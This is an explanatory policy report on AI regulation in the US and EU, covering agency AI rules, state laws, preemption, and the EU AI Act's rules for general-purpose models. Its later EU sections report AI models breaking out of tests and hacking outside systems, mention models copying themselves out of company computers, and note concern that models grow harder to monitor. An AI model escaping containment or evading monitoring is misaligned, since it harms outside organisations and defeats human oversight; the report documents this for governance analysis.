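President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. It also called for rules on federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget issued these rules in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

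President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but most of the rules for agencies survived in revised form. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the budget office's director, sets out the current version. The Biden rules had separate categories for uses that affected people's rights and uses that affected their safety, but the new memorandum has a single category, high-impact AI (ML Strategies, 2025).

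A use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding on benefits and hiring federal staff.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score claims for likely fraud. Detecting fraud is on the list, so the use is presumed to be high-impact. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The official cannot argue only that a person makes the final decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the official could argue that investigators decide from other evidence and that the score is only a minor factor.

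An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use:

1. Test the system before using it, in conditions that reflect the real world.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.
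7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must state the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Like the NIST framework, the memorandum sets no limit on how much risk that official may accept.

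The minimum practices have several exceptions. The chief AI officer can waive one if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and reconsider it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the whole memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

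An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone whom the fraud software wrongly accuses cannot sue the agency for skipping a test that the memorandum requires, and would have to rely on other law.

### What did agencies do by the deadline?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and looked at their public inventories of AI uses for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results.

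| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to development |
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; reported full compliance |
| NASA | One high-impact use; monitoring still in development and independent review unfinished |
| State | Two high-impact uses, neither with information on appeals; retired a third |
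| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

The deadline clearly had some effect, since several agencies withdrew systems or documented their safeguards. Reclassification is harder to judge. The Department of Energy could be right to reclassify Copilot, since an office assistant may well not be a principal basis for any important decision. But changing a label is also the easiest way to comply, and the agency that chooses the label benefits from the change. Providers who claim an exemption under the EU's AI Act have the same incentive.

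Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

The missing inventories are more worrying because of the systems involved, such as Mobile Fortify, a Homeland Security app that agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the long government shutdowns the department had been through were no excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that many of the practices date from the Biden rules, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024.

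The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found older gaps at the Small Business Administration, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, and released its first in March 2026. Meanwhile, agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

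Inventories show whether an agency has followed a procedure, but not whether its AI works well. For example, Veterans Affairs uses high-impact AI to help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, but a completed form does not show how many cancers the software misses or whether doctors would miss more without it.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. As with other devices, the rules depend on the risk to patients.

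| Class | Risk | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Most devices need no FDA review before sale |
| II | Moderate | The manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| III | High, such as devices that sustain life | The manufacturer must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective |

Most AI devices reach the market through a comparison with an existing product. This is quicker than full approval, but it often does not require a clinical trial, and the existing product may itself have reached the market the same way. If there is no suitable product for comparison, a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo.

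Manufacturers must also manage risk after release and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout a product's development and production.

Manufacturers may want to retrain the AI in a medical device often, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what new risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

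Suppose a company sells software that flags signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software twice a year with scans from more hospitals. Before each release, the software must find at least 94 per cent of strokes in a fixed test set, and at least 92 per cent with each brand of scanner.

A new version finds 95 per cent overall but only 89 per cent with one brand, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company needs a new review to offer the software for children, because the plan covers only adults. The AI Act similarly lets providers of high-risk systems make planned changes without a new conformity assessment.

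In this example, the company proposes the limits, but the FDA examines them before patients depend on the result. This is stricter than the self-assessment that the AI Act allows most providers of systems for its listed high-risk uses to carry out, but it applies much more narrowly. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is not legally a device if the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendation, and neither is software that only helps a hospital with administration.

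### Banking

Banks used models to predict defaults and losses long before the current wave of AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The guidance recommended that people independent of a model's developers test and challenge the model.

In April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is likely to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based.

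The guidance is also less demanding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to the accounting firm KPMG. They will object if poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of law. The guidance is therefore less binding than a rule, but it is harder to ignore than the NIST framework because a large bank's examiners can ask to see how the bank manages its models.

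The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, as the consultancy Patomak explains in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, but it still covers other AI models. A bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional machine learning model should therefore follow it. If the bank replaced that model with an agent that read applicants' documents and recommended a decision, the guidance would no longer apply, even though an applicant could be refused the same loan.

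General banking law would still apply to the bank's use of the agent. Lenders must also be able to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, whatever technology they use. For now, the guidance leaves out the newest technology, with which banks have the least experience. The supervisors plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, and may later extend the guidance to cover it.

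### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the closest American equivalent to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care decisions. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI treats or affects protected groups.

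Under the 2024 act, for example, a Denver retailer that used software to rank 400 job applicants and interviewed the top 40 would have needed a risk management programme based on the NIST framework or a comparable standard. It would also have had to assess the software's impact at least once a year, and tell the state's attorney general if it discovered that the software had discriminated. If the retailer had met all the act's requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act would have exempted some smaller deployers from some of these requirements.

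The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

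By then, a bipartisan committee had recommended a narrower law. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links its creation to worries about overregulation, pressure from the Trump administration and the EU's own delay. Senators introduced the bill on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

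The new act removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and the requirement for impact assessments. In their place, it gives people information and some rights when software "materially influences" a decision about them. A ranking that affects who gets an interview would count. The full text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives the retailer and its supplier these duties:

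- The supplier must explain the software's intended uses, known limitations and risks, and the kinds of data it used for training.
- The retailer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the software. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe in plain language what part the software played.
- If a rejected applicant asks, it must explain how to correct wrong personal data, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
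- Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

The human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. Applicants have a right to correct a wrong date of employment, for example, but not the score itself.

These rights could help someone whom the software rejected because of a mistake in a file. They help much less if the software ranks women slightly too low, because each of the 360 rejected applicants can ask for a review of their own case but cannot see the pattern. The impact assessment required by the 2024 act could have revealed it. The retailer may still choose to test for bias, and individuals can still sue under existing discrimination law, but not for breaches of the new act itself.

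As of December 2026, therefore, neither version of Colorado's AI law imposes duties on companies. The new version's duties begin on 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. The case was still ongoing in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

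The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. Weiser's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this promise does not bind anyone in future (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and a cost estimate. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Jena Griswold won the November election for attorney general and will inherit the decisions on enforcement (Law360 profiles her in *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

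### Texas and California

Texas does not require private companies to manage AI risks. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent.

The Texas act gives companies a defence, a form of safe harbour, if they discover a violation themselves. One way to qualify is to find the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, any changes NIST makes to it will also affect what counts as compliance under the act.

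The defence may be of limited use. If the retailer's software ranks women too low by accident, the retailer has not broken this law, so it needs no defence. If its managers intended the result, they are unlikely to have found it through honest risk management. The defence is most useful to a company whose review uncovers deliberate misconduct by a few employees. A company that fears claims over unintended bias has more reason to look at federal discrimination law, which still applies in Texas.

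California's privacy agency has issued rules that are closer to compulsory risk management. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households.

A covered business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. It must do the same before several other activities, including selling personal information. The assessment weighs the benefits against privacy harms, which include discrimination, and describes the safeguards. The aim is to restrict or stop the activity if its risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself makes that judgment.

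This duty has applied to new activities since January 2026. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities they had started before then. By April 2028, they must send the privacy agency summary information with an executive's sworn confirmation. The agency can also demand the full reports.

California's separate duties on notices, access and opting out begin on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds that California defines automated decisions much more narrowly than Colorado does, because the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making. The retailer's hiring decision is not automated in this sense if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and can change the result. A recruiter who approves the top 40 without reviewing them does not meet this standard.

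The table compares how the laws treat the retailer's ranking software, assuming it hires in all three states.

| Law | Does it cover the software? | Must the retailer assess the risks? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Yes | Yes, at least once a year | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Yes | No | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's act | Only if the retailer intends to discriminate | No | In force |
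| California's privacy rules | Only if no recruiter properly reviews the ranking | Yes, if the rules cover the software | Assessments required since January 2026; other duties start on 1 January 2027 |

California's narrow definition gives the retailer a reason to put a qualified recruiter in charge, which may be an improvement. It also lets the retailer avoid the assessment for automated decisions even if the recruiter usually follows the ranking. Other activities, such as processing sensitive personal information, could still require an assessment.

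Other states' laws cover different subjects. Mills reports that Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and several states regulate the developers of frontier models.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws on AI when it acts within its constitutional powers, but it has not passed a general law that does so.

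In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Senators tried to save a version of the ban by tying it to federal broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. The Senate vote shows how unpopular the ban had become, but the 99 senators did not necessarily oppose every form of preemption. Some wanted Congress to write federal protections first.

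President Trump tried a different route in December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one told federal officials to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and make some broadband money conditional on states not having them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider whether federal rules could override state ones.
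- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress. It would spare state rules on some subjects, such as child safety and the state's own use of AI.

The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results.

The government's legal arguments are uncertain. One argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold there came from other states. Effects outside a state are therefore not enough to make its law invalid. Free speech arguments may be stronger against laws that control an AI model's output than against laws that require an employer to notify applicants.

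The Colorado case has not settled these questions. The temporary order of April 2026 blocked enforcement of the 2024 act without a final ruling on whether the act was lawful, and the legislature then repealed it. The lawsuit and federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but so did two years of business objections and the governor's reservations, which EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) mentions.

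Congress has since considered narrower proposals. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws on AI development. The bill would therefore probably affect state laws on frontier models more than duties on employers and banks that use AI, though rules such as Colorado's, which also apply to developers, could be hard to classify. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

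In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill on AI safety. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the talks came amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their most capable models. But Congress seemed unlikely to act quickly. The only AI measure it could plausibly have passed before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

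Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, which makes federal rules for AI companies more likely and a law that only blocks state rules less likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a chance for a limited law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. Londono notes that President Trump, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep varying but thinks a federal standard is possible.

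A compromise would have to combine some preemption of state laws, which the president wants, with some federal duties, which Democrats want. If the two sides cannot agree, the states will keep writing the rules for most private uses of AI.

### One national rule or many state rules?

The hiring example illustrates the case for a national rule. The retailer uses the same software in three states, but each state's law defines its scope differently. Comparing the definitions burdens a start-up that sells the software more than it burdens a large company. Software also crosses state borders easily, so a large state's rules can determine what people elsewhere can buy.

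National rules could also give people more equal protection. An applicant in Denver will soon have a right to an explanation that an applicant in Dallas lacks, even if the same software rejected both.

The main argument for state action is that Congress has failed to write a national rule despite having years to do so, and a ban on state laws would therefore leave many uses of AI without specific rules. States also have long experience with consumer protection, insurance and employment, and they can try different methods and compare the results. Colorado's experience partly supports this. Its lawmakers found their first act hard to put into practice and changed it within two years. But because the act never applied, nobody learned whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination, and companies spent those two years preparing for duties they never had.

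A federal AI law could set a minimum and let states add stricter rules, as the federal medical privacy law does. This would protect people in states that have done little, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. A single national standard that states could not exceed would solve that problem, but any weakness in it would affect every state.

Whether a federal law should replace state AI laws depends on what it would contain. If it required companies to test important decision tools for bias and gave people a way to challenge the results, those protections could justify losing the states' local experiments. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected contained no such requirements.

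## How does the EU manage the risks of the most capable models?

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities because these models have no single purpose to classify. The same language model can write a poem, mark an essay or look for flaws in a bank's software. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended use. According to the European Parliament, Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

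A model is a component, and a system is the product that someone builds with it. The exam-marking company might build its software on another developer's language model. If that model undervalues essays in a regional dialect, every marking tool that uses it may do the same, and the exam company may be unable to fix the flaw in the model itself. Other dangers, such as help with breaking into computer networks, exist whatever product the model is used in. The AI Act therefore gives the model's provider duties separate from those of the system's provider.

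### Duties of every model provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model only loosely, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

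Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

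### Which models pose systemic risk?

The Act has stricter rules for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

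Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. The models in the table are hypothetical.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below the mark for a general-purpose model |
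| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose model |
| 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A provider may know this before training starts because it has to allocate the computation in advance, according to a recital reproduced by Hannes Snellman. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

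The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, data, computation, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

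### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Efficient developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet a month later R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

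The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A model can also perform better by using more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. As hardware gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching the threshold already cost only tens of millions of euros.

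Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024. Similarly, the recital in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change with the technology and be supplemented with benchmarks. Computation is also practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas test scores are available only afterwards and depend on how hard the testers try.

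This approach is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because crossing it leads to an assessment, not a ban. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, which escape the extra duties unless the Commission designates them. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026. As training becomes more efficient, the EU will depend more on designation.

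### What does the Code of Practice require?

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which covers safety in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The developer of the 500-billion-parameter model in the table, for example, could choose to follow the Code.

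The developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and respond as they grow. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and then give the AI Office a copy. The framework also sets points during training for quick, often automated tests, so that the developer can discover dangerous abilities before training ends.

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

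- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for how each harm could occur.

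It then evaluates the model. Testers may give it questions and practical tasks, attack its safeguards, or measure how much it helps a novice. They must try hard to bring out its abilities, since a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. The results feed into an estimate of how likely and severe each harm is.

To decide what the results mean, the developer defines risk tiers in advance, mainly by capability. For cyber offence it might use these, which are invented:

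| Tier | Well-defended test networks the model breaks into unaided | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 5% | Ordinary refusals and monitoring |
| 2 | 5% to 30% | Security functions for verified users only; constant monitoring |
| 3 | More than 30% | No release |

The model breaks into four networks out of 100, which seems to put it in tier 1. But with so few trials the true rate could be almost 10 per cent. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so the developer has decided to apply the tier 2 response to any result above 3 per cent. It adds the safeguards, tests whether users can get round them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer has to reduce the risk before proceeding, for instance by delaying or restricting the release.

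As with the exam software, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no limit on the number of successful break-ins.

Security measures protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards. The developer must guard at least against insiders and against criminals and other attackers who do not work for a state. The Code's insider threats include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers.

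The developer records all this in a model report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time of release. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

The Code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while expertise is scarce, but it leaves room for a half-hearted search. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for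 qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The time limit for a first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Time for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
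| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Who signed the Code?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. By the summer of 2026, most providers of the most advanced models had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

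xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta has a point about scope, because the Act does not spell out many of the Code's procedures, such as the rules for choosing outside evaluators. Its complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code still has the same legal duties and must work out for itself how to show that it meets them.

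### Why does the Code not bring a presumption of compliance?

The Act allows a provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard gives a legal presumption of compliance. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Independent experts, not the European standards bodies, drafted the Code in less than a year. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate, but this did not make it a standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

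This affects what the hypothetical developer must prove. If it had followed a standard that covered its cyber tests, the AI Office would need a reason to rebut the presumption that it complies. Under the Code, the developer offers its tests as evidence and the AI Office decides whether they are enough. Signing the Code still has practical benefits, because the AI Office can concentrate on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign may have to answer more questions.

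### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, but in March 2026 an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

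Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Two incidents disclosed shortly before then showed why it might need these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

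The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that some of the companies were Chinese.

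Accounts differ on how many companies received questions about safety. Reuters reports more than 30. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives that figure for copyright requests and says the safety questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models. It retells a Euractiv interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Nemko Digital's account seems more plausible, because only a few companies have such models. The safety questions covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, what companies did with the evaluators' advice, and monitoring after release.

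On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests for information. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The scientific panel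 contributed some of the questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These are only questions so far, and by early December the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, restriction on a model or finding of a breach. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary and to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their computation and test results. Questionnaire answers are also declarations by the provider, so the AI Office will learn more if it uses its power to test the models itself.

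### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority, but Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire life cycle.

The lawyers have the better argument about a model that its developer never releases. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test hardly fits that definition. The preamble also indicates that the duties do not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

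The Commission has clearer authority over companies that already sell advanced models in the EU. They must assess the risk of losing control of those models, and an escape by a closely related model is relevant evidence. Signatories have also promised to assess risks throughout development. A gap remains for dangerous models that a company keeps for itself, which can attack outside organisations long before the company puts them on the market.

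## How does the US manage the risks of the most capable models?

No federal law requires developers to have their most capable AI models checked before release. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the largest developers have made voluntary promises to two presidents. Since June 2026, the federal government has also asked to examine new models early, and that month it used export controls to take two of them off the market.

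### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish their models' capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September.

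The companies' promises about particular models applied only to future ones. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), limited them to generative models more powerful overall than the best one the company had already produced. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than its best without testing it and without breaking its promises.

The Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. Congress never passed such a law. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and California passed its own law later that year.

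### What does California require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. California also counts later training. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model under the act.

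Anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties under SB 53. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

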